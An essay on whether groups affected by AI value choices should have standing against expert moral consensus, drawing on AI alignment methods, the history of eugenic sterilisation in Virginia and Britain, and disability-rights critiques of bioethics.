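# Giving Affected Groups Standing Against Expert Moral Consensus

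## What does it mean to give affected people standing against expert moral opinion?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that gives advice, ranks options or refuses requests acts on some view of what is right, which its developers gave it directly or indirectly. Expert opinion is an obvious source for that view. Physicians, scientists and ethicists have usually spent longer on hard cases than other people have, and their agreement gives developers a firmer basis than personal taste. But experts have also agreed on moral questions and been badly wrong, as when educated professionals broadly supported eugenic sterilisation. A system that takes its values from such a consensus also adopts its errors, and the people harmed may never have been consulted.

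Consulting the general public instead of experts does not remove the difficulty. *Justice After Identity* (2026), a paper on language models and moral disagreement, points out that a system can reflect majority values and still impose serious burdens on minorities. If a system instead resists a common prejudice, it departs from what many people think, and critics can accuse it of failing to represent human values at all.

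Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, describe a choice between "epistocratic" approaches, in which the rules for an AI system come from moral theories or recognised experts, and "democratic" ones, in which they come from the people the system affects. They think it plausible that experts have biases that lead to verdicts against certain groups, and that members of those groups, given a say, would mostly not disadvantage themselves. They also warn critics of expertise that someone has to estimate how large the risk of bias is and show that a public procedure does not run the same risk.

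### Standing, affected groups and expert consensus

The word *standing* comes from law, where a person with standing may bring a case or take part in one, generally because they have a sufficient connection to it. Seth Baum (2020) applies the word to AI in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, where someone has standing if the process that sets an AI system's ethics includes their ethical views. (Kevin Baum, Steingrüber's co-author, is a different person.) A somewhat wider sense is more useful for comparing institutions. In this sense, standing is a recognised claim to have one's view count in a decision, ranging from a right to be heard to a veto.

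Having standing differs from having one's interests considered. A hospital board may think carefully and kindly about what would be good for disabled patients without asking any of them. *Effective voice* is standing that can change the outcome.

An *affected group* consists of people whose lives a decision would change and who share the feature that exposes them to it. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) uses a broader term, "stakeholder population", for everyone an AI system will affect. A rule for allocating kidneys affects every patient on the waiting list, but if it gives fewer points to patients over 65, those patients are the affected group. The shared feature matters because the same people lose each time the rule applies.

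*Expert moral consensus* is broad agreement on a moral question among people treated as authorities on it, whether or not they deserve that treatment. Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, distinguishes strong from weak moral experts. A strong expert knows the correct moral position and reasons reliably from it. A weak expert knows which positions philosophers consider potentially correct and can work out what follows from each. Mintz-Woo claims only weak expertise for moral philosophers. He argues that even if one group did arrive at the right moral beliefs more often than others, there is no generally reliable way to identify that group. So a panel may agree, without any error in reasoning, on which patients would gain the most healthy years, and still not have shown that healthy years are what should be maximised.

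A moral consensus can look more convincing than it is because many experts share it. Condorcet's jury theorem holds that if voters judge independently, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. Steingrüber and Baum note that defenders of expert rule could apply the theorem to an electorate of only experts, but that real voters almost never satisfy its conditions. Experts seem especially likely to fail the independence condition. If a thousand physicians learned the same assumption from the same textbooks, their agreement may be little more informative than that of ten.

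### Four strengths of standing

A right to be heard is the weakest form of standing. Decision-makers must receive the group's testimony, and perhaps answer it, but they may then make the same decision they would have made without it. This does some good when they didn't know a fact and are willing to learn it.

Evidential weight is more demanding because it requires decision-makers to treat the group's view as evidence, either about the facts (such as what living with a condition is like) or about the moral question itself, and to revise their own view as much as that evidence warrants. But they still judge how much it warrants. A panel that thinks a group's testimony unreliable can discount it to almost nothing and still claim to have weighed it.

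Extra voting weight removes the experts' discretion, because each member of the group counts for more than one in the tally whatever the experts think of their reasons. Baum cites the United States Senate as a precedent, since its designers gave every state two senators regardless of population to protect small states. The strict alternative, one vote per person, is also a form of standing, but ten people among a hundred can lose every vote. The extra weight they need for an effective voice depends on the size of the group and on how strongly everyone else leans the other way.

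A veto lets the group block an option regardless of the totals. In moral theory, it most resembles a right. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes rights as individuals' claims against collectives. These claims "resist aggregation", so adding up benefits to other people does not override them. Unlike a right, which can protect someone who never speaks and which experts may well have written, a veto takes effect only when the group, or a person acting for it, uses it. If two groups hold vetoes and each rejects what the other demands, they can block every option. Baum describes a similar deadlock over values that people refuse to trade. One person holds that nobody may pollute beyond a limit, another that nobody may restrict how people drive, and a program that measures the strength of the two views could find both infinitely strong.

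### How an AI system acquires values

A large language model first learns to predict text, mostly from the internet. Conitzer and colleagues note that a model with only this training may produce repetitive or harmful text, so developers train it further. The main method has been *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In its basic form, human raters pick the better of two answers to the same prompt by some criterion, such as helpfulness. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to score answers in a way that fits the raters' choices. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

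The method assumes that all the choices reflect one true scoring function plus random noise, so it can treat a minority's considered objection as error. Even when raters disagree because they hold different values, it returns one score for each answer. It therefore performs *value aggregation*, which means combining many people's moral views or preferences into one standard. Conitzer and colleagues call this implicit version of it opaque or flawed.

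Written principles are the other main route. In *constitutional AI*, developers write a set of principles, and a model revises its own answers to fit them. A model also uses the principles to compare pairs of answers, and its choices replace the human choices used in RLHF. Anthropic, which makes Claude, once used a list of standalone principles. It now uses a long explanatory document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). According to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the document to construct training data, including rankings of possible responses.

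The constitution's distinction between "principals" and third parties bears directly on standing. Claude should give weight to the instructions of principals, who include the businesses that build on it and the people who use it, and to the interests of third parties. When a doctor consults Claude about a patient, the patient is ordinarily a third party, so Claude should consider the patient's interests, but the patient has no say in what it does. Anthropic reports that it sought feedback on the constitution from external experts and earlier versions of Claude, and hopes that an outside community of critics will form. Askell and colleagues expect that parts of their current thinking will later look misguided, "and perhaps even deeply wrong in retrospect".

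Philosophers disagree about how much to blame on the techniques. *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), the MINT research group's summary of an article by Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov, reports their argument that where reasonable people disagree, RLHF, constitutional AI and crowdsourced moral judgements don't give controversial outputs enough justification or political legitimacy. Steingrüber and Baum answer that this mistakes tools for policies, since either experts or affected people could write the principles or decide what the raters' data should contain. That seems right about the techniques, but it offers little reassurance about any particular system, because somebody has already chosen who rates its outputs or writes its principles.

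### Three decisions that designers cannot leave to the AI

Some proposals try to have the machine learn what people value so that designers don't have to choose its values. The most ambitious is coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that an extremely powerful AI should act on the views people would hold if they were as intelligent as it is. Baum objects that society has no single view for the machine to learn. The result depends on three decisions, and different choices can produce very different behaviour.

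*Standing* is the decision about whose views to include. If a self-driving car learns its driving style from its occupants, they have standing but the people who live with the pollution don't. Children are a harder case. About a quarter of the human population is under 15, and elections routinely leave them out.

*Measurement* means deciding how to learn what those people's views are. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learns from her driving will drive fast, while one that asks her how she ought to drive will save energy, and either could be said to follow her true values. Published measurements can be just as inconsistent. He cites a review of 41 studies of how steeply people discount future gains and losses, in which the annual rates ranged from −6%, where the future counts for more than the present, to infinity, where it counts for nothing.

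Baum also doesn't trust careful reflection to correct the measurements. The philosopher David Benatar reasoned his way to the view that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out, and Baum suspects that common sense did better. One philosopher is weak evidence about reflection in general, and Baum leaves open whether such cases are outliers or the norm. Still, Benatar's case is a reason not to assume that the people who have thought longest about a moral question have the safest answer.

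*Aggregation* is the decision about how to combine the views. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 voters rank three options, A, B and C, and the same ballots produce a different winner under each of three methods. C wins under a points system that gives two points for a first place and one for a second. A wins if the option with the fewest first places is eliminated and its supporters' votes move to their next choice. The third method compares the options two at a time, which produces a cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. B wins when the narrowest of those victories is dropped.

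The AI system could study these decisions itself, but if it did so by consulting people, it would already need a list of people to consult, a way of interpreting their answers and a rule for combining them. Baum compares this to the first extension of the vote to women in the United States and elsewhere, which happened when men voted for it. Designers who don't specify these choices still make them by default. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, for example, learned from whoever talked to it most, and a vocal minority of users soon taught it obscenities. This was an early case of people manipulating whose views counted.

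Baum concludes that learning values from society can at most reduce how far designers impose their own. His argument does not oblige them to decide alone. They could ask disability organisations to help draw up the list of people to consult, or let people left off the list appeal. Someone still has to make the first choice about whom to involve, and it matters a good deal whether outsiders can see and contest that choice.

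### An invented example: advice on scarce treatment

This case and its numbers are fictional. An AI system advises a hospital that does not have enough of a treatment for everyone who may need it. The decision affects 100 people, 90 non-disabled and 10 disabled, and the system can follow one of two rules.

Rule A ranks patients by the *quality-adjusted life years* (QALYs) that treatment is expected to give them. QALYs are years of life multiplied by a health score, where 1 is full health and 0 is death. Ten years at a score of 0.7 count as 7 QALYs, compared with 10 for ten years in full health. Rule A can therefore rank a disabled patient below a non-disabled patient even when both would live equally long, which is one reason disability-rights critics object to QALYs. Rule B ranks patients by their chance of survival, without using the health score.

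Each person rates both rules from 0 (unacceptable) to 1 (fully acceptable).

| | People | Rule A: expected QALYs | Rule B: chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-disabled | 90 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Disabled | 10 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Plain average | 100 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

Rule A averages (90 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.1) / 100 = 0.55, and Rule B averages (90 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.6) / 100 = 0.51. Rule A wins both on the average and in a majority vote, by 90 to 10.

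The vote and the average both favor Rule A, but only the average takes into account how much each person cares, provided that a given rating means the same thing from one person as from another, which is a large assumption. Each disabled person rates Rule A 0.5 lower than Rule B, while each non-disabled person rates it 0.1 higher. Because there are nine times as many non-disabled people, their small preferences add up to 9 points, while the disabled people's larger preferences add up to 5.

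This result depends on all three of Baum's decisions. If the developers had asked people only to pick a rule, as raters pick an answer in basic RLHF, the data would not show how strongly the disabled people objected. If they had consulted only non-disabled people, Rule A would have led by 0.10. Including the 10 disabled people on equal terms cuts the lead to 0.04, and the system still recommends Rule A.

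## What say did the targets of eugenic sterilisation have?

Eugenicists wanted to improve the human population by controlling who had children. Francis Galton coined the word *eugenics* in 1883, and within a generation American states were sterilising people on eugenic grounds. According to Lazarus (2026), the supposed signs of inferior heredity included poverty, epilepsy, alcoholism, criminality, intellectual disability and immigrant status.

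Eugenic sterilisation had wide support among educated professionals. According to Encyclopedia Virginia's *Buck v. Bell (1927)*, scientists and physicians gathered family histories to show that mental illness and criminality were inherited, and many Progressive reformers took up the cause because it seemed modern. By 1917 sixteen states had laws authorising medical procedures on people in institutions. States sterilised 8,515 people between 1907 and 1927 and almost 28,000 in the next ten years. But many scientists and sociologists thought the evidence linking crime to heredity was too weak. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote in 1929 that scientific knowledge could not yet justify wider sterilisation, though he did not rule it out in future.

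The targets of eugenic sterilisation had more say in some places and years than in others. The best-documented case is Virginia, where the law eventually gave each target a hearing, a guardian and a right of appeal.

### Why Virginia's law included a hearing

The Virginia Colony for Epileptics and Feebleminded, a state institution near Lynchburg, held people whom officials had labelled "feebleminded". Officials applied the term loosely, to people of low intelligence and often to people whose sexual behaviour they disapproved of. The Colony's superintendent, a physician named Albert Priddy, began sterilising women there in 1916 under a law that referred only to "moral, medical and surgical treatment". *Three Generations, No Imbeciles*, by the legal historian Paul Lombardo (1985), traces what followed using private letters and the minutes of the Colony's board.

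In September 1916 Richmond police arrested Willie Mallory and eight of her children while her husband, George, was away at work at a sawmill. A commission declared her and two of her daughters feebleminded. She later testified that the doctor had asked whether she could tell if there was salt in the bread and whether she knew how to tie her shoes. He then said he couldn't "get that woman in". A probation officer told him to write that she was "unable to control her nerves". At the Colony, Priddy sterilised Mrs Mallory and her daughter Jessie. He kept the other daughter, fourteen-year-old Nannie, for more than a year.

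George Mallory hired a lawyer and wrote to Priddy to demand Nannie's return. He told Priddy, "I am a humanbeen as well as you are", and Priddy threatened to have him arrested if he wrote again. Officials had sent the younger children to a children's society. The courts ordered their release and Nannie's because those officials had not followed the procedure required by law, and Nannie left the Colony without being sterilised.

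Mrs Mallory's own claim, for $5,000 in damages, failed when a jury accepted Priddy's defence that her operation had been medically necessary. Even so, the suit had consequences. A later account has the judge warning Priddy to sterilise nobody else until the law changed, and Joseph DeJarnette, who ran another state hospital, recalled that it frightened every superintendent in Virginia into stopping. (Priddy's records suggest that he carried on more discreetly, giving "pelvic disease" as the reason for each operation.)

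The Mallorys had a limited but effective say. They chose their own lawyer, had judges whom Priddy did not control, and changed what happened to Nannie. The superintendents responded by trying to change the law. Their hastily written first bill got one vote in committee, and DeJarnette remembered the legislators laughing at it. Priddy then turned to Aubrey Strode, a lawyer and state senator who had helped to found the Colony. In 1920 the legislature passed two of Strode's bills. One covered superintendents' legal costs when inmates sued for release, and the other declared every current inmate lawfully committed.

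A law that openly permitted sterilisation was harder to write, because courts elsewhere had struck such laws down. A federal court in Iowa (1914) and the Indiana Supreme Court (1921) objected that the laws lacked procedural safeguards, although the United States Supreme Court later reversed the Iowa decision on other grounds. Courts in New Jersey, Michigan and New York found that their states' laws denied people equal protection.

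Strode therefore wrote the safeguards into his bill. A superintendent had to petition a board and notify the patient, who had a guardian, a hearing that she attended and a right of appeal to the courts. Strode told the Colony's board he had prepared the act so carefully that he considered the danger of a procedural challenge negligible. The bill became law in March 1924 with only two dissenting votes. Lombardo attributes its passage more to a state budget crisis than to eugenic theory, since sterilised patients could leave the institutions and earn their own living.

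So Virginia added the hearing to its law on the advice of the Colony's ally, who needed it to satisfy judges. Nobody in this account had asked the inmates what kind of hearing would help them.

### Carrie Buck's hearing and trial

Priddy did not want to face another lawsuit, so he proposed a test case before anyone was sterilised under the new act. The board chose Carrie Buck, who was eighteen. Her foster parents had petitioned to commit her when she became pregnant. She later said that their nephew had raped her.

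Carrie Buck received everything the act promised. At her hearing in September 1924, Strode, now acting for the Colony, asked whether she had anything to say. "No sir, I have not, it is up to my people," she replied. Lombardo interprets her answer as showing that she believed others would protect her.

The state paid her guardian, Robert Shelton, for each patient he represented. For at least ten years the Colony used no other guardian, and he sometimes appeared for as many as twenty-five people at one sitting. The work was so light that he agreed to take less than the statutory fee.

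The board told Shelton to find "some competent lawyer" for the appeal, and he chose Irving Whitehead. Whitehead had been Strode's friend since boyhood. He had sat on the Colony's first board, where he regularly moved to approve Priddy's sterilisations, including those of Willie and Jessie Mallory. Two months before Carrie Buck arrived, the Colony had opened a building partly named after Whitehead.

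At the trial in November 1924, Strode presented eight witnesses from around Buck's home town, two physicians and a eugenics researcher. Seven of the eleven either had never met her or would not give an opinion on her mental condition. Strode also submitted written testimony from Harry Laughlin, a leading eugenicist who had never examined her and who took his facts about her from Priddy's letters. Whitehead called no witnesses. He could have shown the court that Buck had reached the sixth grade in five years of school, and that a teacher had written "very good" beside her name for conduct and lessons. He could also have questioned the foster parents, who had a family reputation to protect. A social worker testified that Buck's seven-month-old baby was "not quite normal", which was supposed to show that the defect was hereditary, but the child later made her school's honour roll.

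Lombardo concludes that Whitehead lost on purpose. The Colony's board minutes support this more strongly than Whitehead's old friendships do, since lawyers and officials in a small place tend to know each other. In December 1925, after Virginia's highest court had ruled against Buck, Whitehead and Strode together advised the board that the case was "in admirable shape" to go to the Supreme Court. Whitehead did eventually argue there that the operation violated his client's bodily integrity, but a lawyer trying to win would hardly have given the other side that advice.

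In his brief to the Supreme Court, Strode argued that Buck had received due process because she was given notice, a guardian, the oversight of a state board and the right to appeal. The Court was satisfied with the procedure and upheld the law on 2 May 1927 by eight votes to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote of Buck, her mother and her daughter that "three generations of imbeciles are enough". Appeal judges work largely from the trial record, and Whitehead had left almost nothing in it that favoured his client. He first attacked the science of eugenics when he asked the Court to rehear the case, and the Court refused. Priddy had died by then, and his successor, John Bell, sterilised Carrie Buck that October. Virginia went on to sterilise about 8,300 people by 1972.

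Comparing Carrie Buck's case with the Mallorys' gives reason to doubt that procedure is enough protection. The Mallorys got Nannie back because officials had skipped steps that the law required. Buck could not make that complaint because officials had followed every step. A hearing, a guardian and two levels of appeal gave her a right to be heard, but the people who wanted to sterilise her helped choose who spoke for her, and her own lawyer kept the facts that might have saved her out of the record.

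It would be a mistake to conclude that the wrong lay only in the misdiagnosis. Lombardo says explicitly that his evidence about Buck's intelligence is no endorsement of surgery on people whom the law described accurately. Those people had the same guardian, and some of them would have been less able than she was to notice that he was doing nothing. (How anyone could choose an honest proxy for a person in that position is a larger problem.)

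### The Commons vote of 21 July 1931

Four years after the Supreme Court's decision, the British House of Commons considered and rejected a milder proposal. According to Hansard, the official record of Parliament, Major Church, a Labour member, asked for leave to introduce a bill under which "mental defectives", the official term of the time, could be sterilised if they or a spouse, parent or guardian applied.

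On paper, the bill gave its targets more say than Virginia's law did. Church said every operation would need the consent of the patient, a relative, a national supervisory body called the Board of Control, and a judicial authority such as a bench of magistrates. The patient would therefore have had a veto.

His speech gave reason to doubt that the veto would have lasted long. He described the bill as "merely a first step", a small experiment whose results would be useful before Parliament considered compulsory sterilisation of "the unfit". He also recommended sterilising "all the defectives", which is hard to reconcile with asking for their consent. He claimed that between 45 and 80 per cent of mental defectives had inherited their condition. He relied on the authority of the medical and scientific professions, social workers, and 53 local councils that had endorsed the principle. He had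 prepared the bill in consultation with the Eugenics Society.

Dr Morgan, from the same party, spoke against the bill. He said the number of defectives only seemed to be growing because doctors were diagnosing them better and looking harder for them. He thought the fear of heredity was exaggerated, and that much of what people blamed on it came from poverty, undernourishment and bad midwifery. He considered the patient's consent worthless, because asking for it was like asking a child of ten to agree to lifelong sterility, and he doubted that a relative had any right to consent in the patient's place.

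He also called the proposal "class legislation". He said that haemophilia, an inherited bleeding disorder, was widespread in European royal families, but that he had never heard an expert recommend sterilising their members. The House refused leave to introduce the bill by 167 votes to 89.

Representation may have helped protect people in Britain from what happened in Virginia. By 1931 working-class voters had their own party in the Commons, and one of its members recognised that the burden would fall on the poor. Morgan's haemophilia argument is the sort that a room of comfortable professionals could easily fail to think of.

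But Morgan was not speaking for the people whom the bill named. He warned that if sterilised defectives were free to move about, they would spread venereal disease and be "a dangerous menace to innocent women and children". He wanted "segregation and socialisation" for them instead, and segregation meant keeping them in institutions. His concern for liberty was strongest when he imagined eugenicists gradually raising the standard of mental fitness so that more and more citizens fell below it. Preventing that would have protected poor people just above the standard. People already below it would have avoided sterilisation but been confined to institutions. None of them spoke in the debate, because the only speakers were two members.

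Party affiliation does not explain the result very well either. Hansard's division list gives no party labels, but those in favour included Ellen Wilkinson and Sir Charles Trevelyan, both prominent in Labour, and Conservatives such as Anthony Eden and R. A. Butler. Those against included Conservatives, Liberals and much of the Labour leadership.

Religion also played some part. Church felt it necessary to say that his bill did not violate "the laws of God and morality", and Morgan ended by calling it pagan and anti-Christian. Pope Pius XI had criticised eugenics in an encyclical less than seven months earlier. Two speeches are not enough to show how many of the 167 voted on religious grounds. Religion may also have mattered in the American case. Pierce Butler, the only justice who voted for Carrie Buck, gave no reasons, but commentators usually attribute his vote to his Catholicism. Neither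 the Pope nor Butler belonged to the group at risk, and they disagreed with the eugenicists because they had a different moral view. Such disagreement is another possible source of correction, and it doesn't depend on giving the affected group standing.

### Whom people trusted

In *Institutions, Beliefs and Ethics* (2007), the philosopher Allen Buchanan rejected a common view that eugenics went wrong because its supporters forgot about rights and thought only of the benefit to society. A group of philosophers debated the article on a University at Buffalo website in 2020, where they set out his reasoning and then attacked most of it.

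As they present it, Buchanan thinks that eugenicists still believed in rights but found ways around them. Some thought a catastrophe was coming in which individual rights must give way. Others saw sterilisation as society defending itself in advance. Some denied that the people concerned had the moral status that rights protect. These arguments all depended on false beliefs about heredity and the people in question, which individuals held because their institutions had taught them to defer to unreliable experts. Some of those experts were biased or had a conflict of interest, and some were not experts at all. People with sound principles and sympathy can still act cruelly if they are misinformed.

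Buchanan's remedy is a discipline he calls social moral epistemology, which studies how institutions produce the beliefs that moral judgement relies on. In another article, *Philosophy and public policy*, Buchanan (2009) argues that practical ethics, as philosophers usually conceive it, neglects the role of false factual beliefs in subverting morality.

The account fits some of what happened in Virginia. Laughlin worked for the Carnegie Institution's Eugenics Record Office, and the trial court admitted his conclusions about a woman he had never met. It fits the legislators less well. They laughed at the superintendents' first bill and passed Strode's when money was short, which doesn't look like deference. It fits Priddy even less. Lombardo portrays him as a moralist who was preoccupied with the sexual conduct of poor women and found eugenics a respectable justification for what he already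 wanted to do. More reliable experts might have taken away that justification without changing his mind.

It is also unclear how much ignorance there was to correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that proponents of eugenic policies knew that biology and environment interact, but were not very concerned with separating the two. Phil Reed, one of the philosophers in the Buffalo discussion, similarly questions their motives. He thinks Buchanan shows only that eugenics was compatible with a belief in rights, and that Buchanan never considers whether the talk of catastrophe was a rationalisation.

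In *Can we learn from eugenics?*, Wikler (1999) rejects four accounts of what might be inherently wrong with eugenic doctrine and concludes that the challenge it leaves for modern genetics is to achieve social justice. Morgan's complaint about the royal families also concerned social justice, and it would have stood even if Church's figures on heredity had been correct.

The most damaging objection to Buchanan comes from Stephen Kershnar, another participant. He finds no conceptual or empirical argument in Buchanan's article that people would have judged eugenics more soundly if they had paid more attention to institutions. If a society decides to check dangerous ideas more strictly before acting on them, somebody must decide which ideas are dangerous, and Kershnar points out that people with other politics would draw up a different list from Buchanan's. The people doing the checking could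 also be as biased as the experts they check, and in 1924 they might well have been the same people.

Kershnar also unintentionally gives a reason to think that better facts would not be enough. He defends sterilising people with severe cognitive disabilities, arguing that they cannot validly consent to pregnancy and would be incompetent parents, and he considers it irrelevant whether Carrie Buck was disabled. Another participant replies that doctors should not damage a healthy body to prevent a birth, when the child may be healthy and relatives could help raise it. Little of this disagreement depends on the genetics of the 1920s. Correcting the experts' factual errors would therefore still leave a moral disagreement, and the people who would be sterilised have an obvious claim to be heard in it.

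The Commons vote goes a little way towards answering Kershnar's main objection. A legislature heard much the same claims about heredity that had persuaded the judges in Virginia, with the same appeal to professional authority, and refused to defer, so at least one institution did better. But the two cases differ too much to show why. The British bill proposed voluntary sterilisation and was not prompted by a budget crisis, and its opponents had class, religious and scientific objections. Neither case can show what effective voice would have achieved for the targets, because they had none in either.

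The Mallory suits come closest to a test. One family with its own lawyer freed a girl and, if DeJarnette's memory was right, halted sterilisations in other hospitals for a time. Six years later the superintendents had a law that met the courts' procedural objections. One family is a very small sample, but this suggests that winning a case is of limited use to a group if its opponents can rewrite the rules afterwards.

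*Buck v. Bell* is one case, but it is enough to show that notice, a hearing, a guardian and an appeal do not guarantee that the people subject to a decision can influence it.

Neither case shows how often an affected group is right when it disagrees with the experts. Sterilisation is a famous example because the experts were wrong. Laughlin had proposed defending it by analogy with compulsory vaccination, Strode adopted the argument, and the Supreme Court relied on *Jacobson v. Massachusetts*, which had upheld a smallpox vaccination law against a man who objected. There, too, medical opinion supported a policy that some of the people subject to it opposed, and few people today think the objectors should have been able to stop it. Any form of standing strong enough to have protected Carrie Buck has to deal with the vaccination case as well. One difference is the size of the burden, since Massachusetts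 fined people five dollars for refusing vaccination, while Virginia's operation was permanent. Whitehead made this point about permanence in his request for a rehearing, after the Court had decided against his client.

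## Did later bioethics misjudge disabled people's lives?

Bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and the life sciences, is about fifty years old. People often describe it, at least in the United States, as a reaction to what doctors did under the Nazis. Wilson (2020), in *Eugenics, Disability, and Bioethics*, thinks this account overstates the field's break with eugenics. The German doctors who recommended sterilisations and directed the killing of more than 200,000 people with supposed disabilities mostly believed they were behaving morally, and they appealed to medical ethics to justify what they did.

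Disability-rights critics say that later bioethicists kept one of the eugenicists' assumptions, that a disabled life is a worse life, and relied on it when advising on which pregnancies to continue and which patients to treat. They do not accuse these bioethicists of wanting compulsory sterilisation back. The assumption that disabled lives are worse is partly factual, so surveys can test it to some extent.

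### Prenatal testing and what it expresses

Adrienne Asch, a social psychologist and bioethicist who was blind, supported a woman's right to end a pregnancy for any reason. But she criticized the researchers who develop prenatal tests and the clinicians who urge women to take them, arguing in *Disability Equality and Prenatal Testing* (2003) that they misunderstand what disability is like.

One of their mistakes, in her view, is to blame an impairment for hardships that other people cause. The *social model* of disability separates an impairment, such as paralysis, from the disadvantages that a society attaches to it. Asch quotes the philosopher Ron Amundson's point that "humans construct buildings", and a building with stairs at the entrance takes away opportunities that a different one would have offered.

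Asch also thinks that people confuse never having a capacity with losing one. Someone paralysed in a car crash has reason to grieve, as people do when they lose anything they value. But Asch denies that being without a capacity is bad in itself, and compares it to being short or finding higher mathematics baffling. She could not see Picasso's paintings, though she was confident that she would have enjoyed them. Sculpture, weaving and music were still open to her, and nobody has time for everything the world offers.

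Several bioethicists accept that society causes some of the difficulty disabled people face but still think it better not to have a disability. Bonnie Steinbock argues that a disability can be useful in unusual circumstances but is ordinarily a disadvantage. Peter Singer points out that people with paralysed legs could not visit untracked wilderness however society was designed. Asch had written in 1989 that the inability to move, see, hear or learn "is not inherently neutral", and Steinbock quotes the passage against her. By 2003 Asch preferred to say that capacities matter because of what they let people do, and that disabled people can do most of those things by other means.

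That works well for blindness and deafness but less well for cystic fibrosis and Duchenne muscular dystrophy, which Asch also includes, because pain, exhaustion and an early death are more than the absence of a skill.

Asch also defends a version of the *expressivist objection*, which concerns what prenatal selection implies about existing people. In Wilson's account of the objection, prenatal testing serves chiefly to find fetuses likely to have an impairment, and people generally expect a woman to end the pregnancy if the test finds one. That expectation implies that such a fetus is not worth carrying to term, so on this argument the practice expresses a strongly negative view of people with the same trait.

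Steinbock denies that the conclusion follows. A couple may want to avoid having a child with spina bifida without valuing people with spina bifida any less, just as a woman may take folic acid to prevent the condition. Wilson replies that taking folic acid expresses only the view that a child would be better off without the condition, while ending an otherwise wanted pregnancy treats it as sufficient reason for that child not to exist. He thinks it is understandable that disabled people hear this as a judgement on themselves, given how societies have treated them.

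Wilson finds a real difference between the two cases, but it shows only that selection involves a harsher judgement of the trait. Parents may be thinking about their own energy, their money or the children they already have. Asch avoids this difficulty by making no claim about parents. She agrees that outsiders should not treat a couple's decision as a message to anyone, and criticises the professionals instead.

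Asch has some evidence for her view. In 1992 Abby Lippman and Benjamin Wilfond reported that families heard very different accounts of Down syndrome and cystic fibrosis depending on when they received counselling. Parents who already had an affected child heard about education, play and relationships, while prospective parents heard mainly about medical complications. She thinks both groups deserved the whole account, and it is hard to see how counsellors who claim to be neutral could disagree.

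*Disability, Relational Equality, and the Expressivist Objection*, a paper in the Hastings Center Report, argues that the expressivist objection needs to explain how a negative message wrongs the people who hear it. The paper finds an explanation, with important limitations, in relational egalitarianism, the view that justice requires people to relate to one another as equals. Disabled activists are not the only people who hear such a message. *Attitudes to prenatal screening among Norwegian citizens* reports that Norwegians appear to believe that prenatal screening expresses degrading views of certain people, and that they worry most about Down syndrome. Yet a majority appeared to support first-trimester screening for all pregnant women.

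Steinbock also replies that prenatal screening spread in the same years that the United States passed the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, so a society can evidently try to prevent disability and include disabled people at once. Asch thought this progress was superficial because disabled people still had less education and work, and courts often ruled against them in discrimination cases. Neither the law nor its disappointing results can establish how screening affects attitudes, because both had many other causes.

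### The card game in *From Chance to Choice*

Allen Buchanan, who blamed eugenics on false beliefs that people learned from unreliable experts, also co-wrote a book that many disability advocates resented. *From Chance to Choice* (2000), written with Dan Brock, Norman Daniels and Daniel Wikler, defends genetic testing and argues that it is compatible with respect for disabled people. The book condemns what eugenicists did, but says that their core notion, that people's lives will probably go better with genes conducive to health, "shines a beacon even as it casts a shadow". Asch begins her article with Wikler's remark that it takes "considerable rhetorical agility" to promote screening while insisting on full respect for disabled adults.

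The four authors accept the social model's distinction between an impairment and the disadvantages that society adds, but they think claims to remove those disadvantages are weaker than the claims of black or gay people against discrimination. They argue that the burden of ending racial discrimination doesn't count morally, because nobody has a legitimate interest in preserving it, whereas the burden of redesigning society so that deafness limits nobody does count. They add that deaf people would still face some limits if all discrimination stopped.

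They explain the difference with a card game. A group of people aged five to fifty want to play together. The five-year-olds cannot take part in contract bridge, but if the group plays "go fish" so that everyone can join in, the adults have a duller evening. On their account, each of us has a "maximizing interest" in belonging to the most productive and rewarding form of cooperation in which we can take part effectively, and including everyone may set back this interest. They allow that disabled people's interest in having work may often outweigh it.

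Advocates dislike the comparison of disabled adults with small children, but they also dispute the reasoning. Inclusion usually gives people more ways of doing something without taking anything away from those who could already do it. Captions help people learning a language as well as deaf viewers, and parents with pushchairs use the ramps that wheelchair users needed. Advocates also do not ask employers to make every job suitable for every person. The limits that would remain without discrimination seem irrelevant to whether the discrimination is just. If women turned out to have some biological disadvantage, that would not weaken their claim to equal treatment.

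The four authors are right that cost counts. The Americans with Disabilities Act excuses an employer from an adjustment that would cause "undue hardship". But their card game allows only one table, so the only way to include more people is to play a simpler game. Most of what disabled people ask for is more like adding a second table, which leaves the first game unchanged.

### Harriet McBryde Johnson and Peter Singer

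Harriet McBryde Johnson was a disability-rights lawyer in Charleston, South Carolina, who had a muscle-wasting disease and used a power wheelchair. *Unspeakable Conversations* (Johnson, 2003) describes her long argument with Singer, which led her to visit his class at Princeton in March 2002.

Johnson reports that Singer defines a person as a being aware of its own existence over time and able to have preferences about its future. Newborn babies are not yet persons by this definition, so Singer would let parents kill a severely disabled baby and have another with a greater chance of happiness. Johnson asked him why he would allow this only for disabled babies if no newborn is a person. He answered, in part, that both biological and adoptive parents prefer healthy babies. She replied that she believed mixed-race babies were about as hard to place for adoption. Singer agreed that it would be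 horrible to kill them for that reason. He said that preferences based on race were unreasonable, but preferences based on ability were not, because disability makes a person "worse off".

The whole disagreement now depended on one premise, which Johnson rejected. She thought there were too many variables. In her view, a condition people have from birth shapes everything about them, and people who become disabled later build satisfying lives within limits that "no one would choose". Singer asked her to imagine a disabled child on a beach, watching other children play. She told him that she had been a child like that, had enjoyed herself without standing or running, and had found people's pity annoying.

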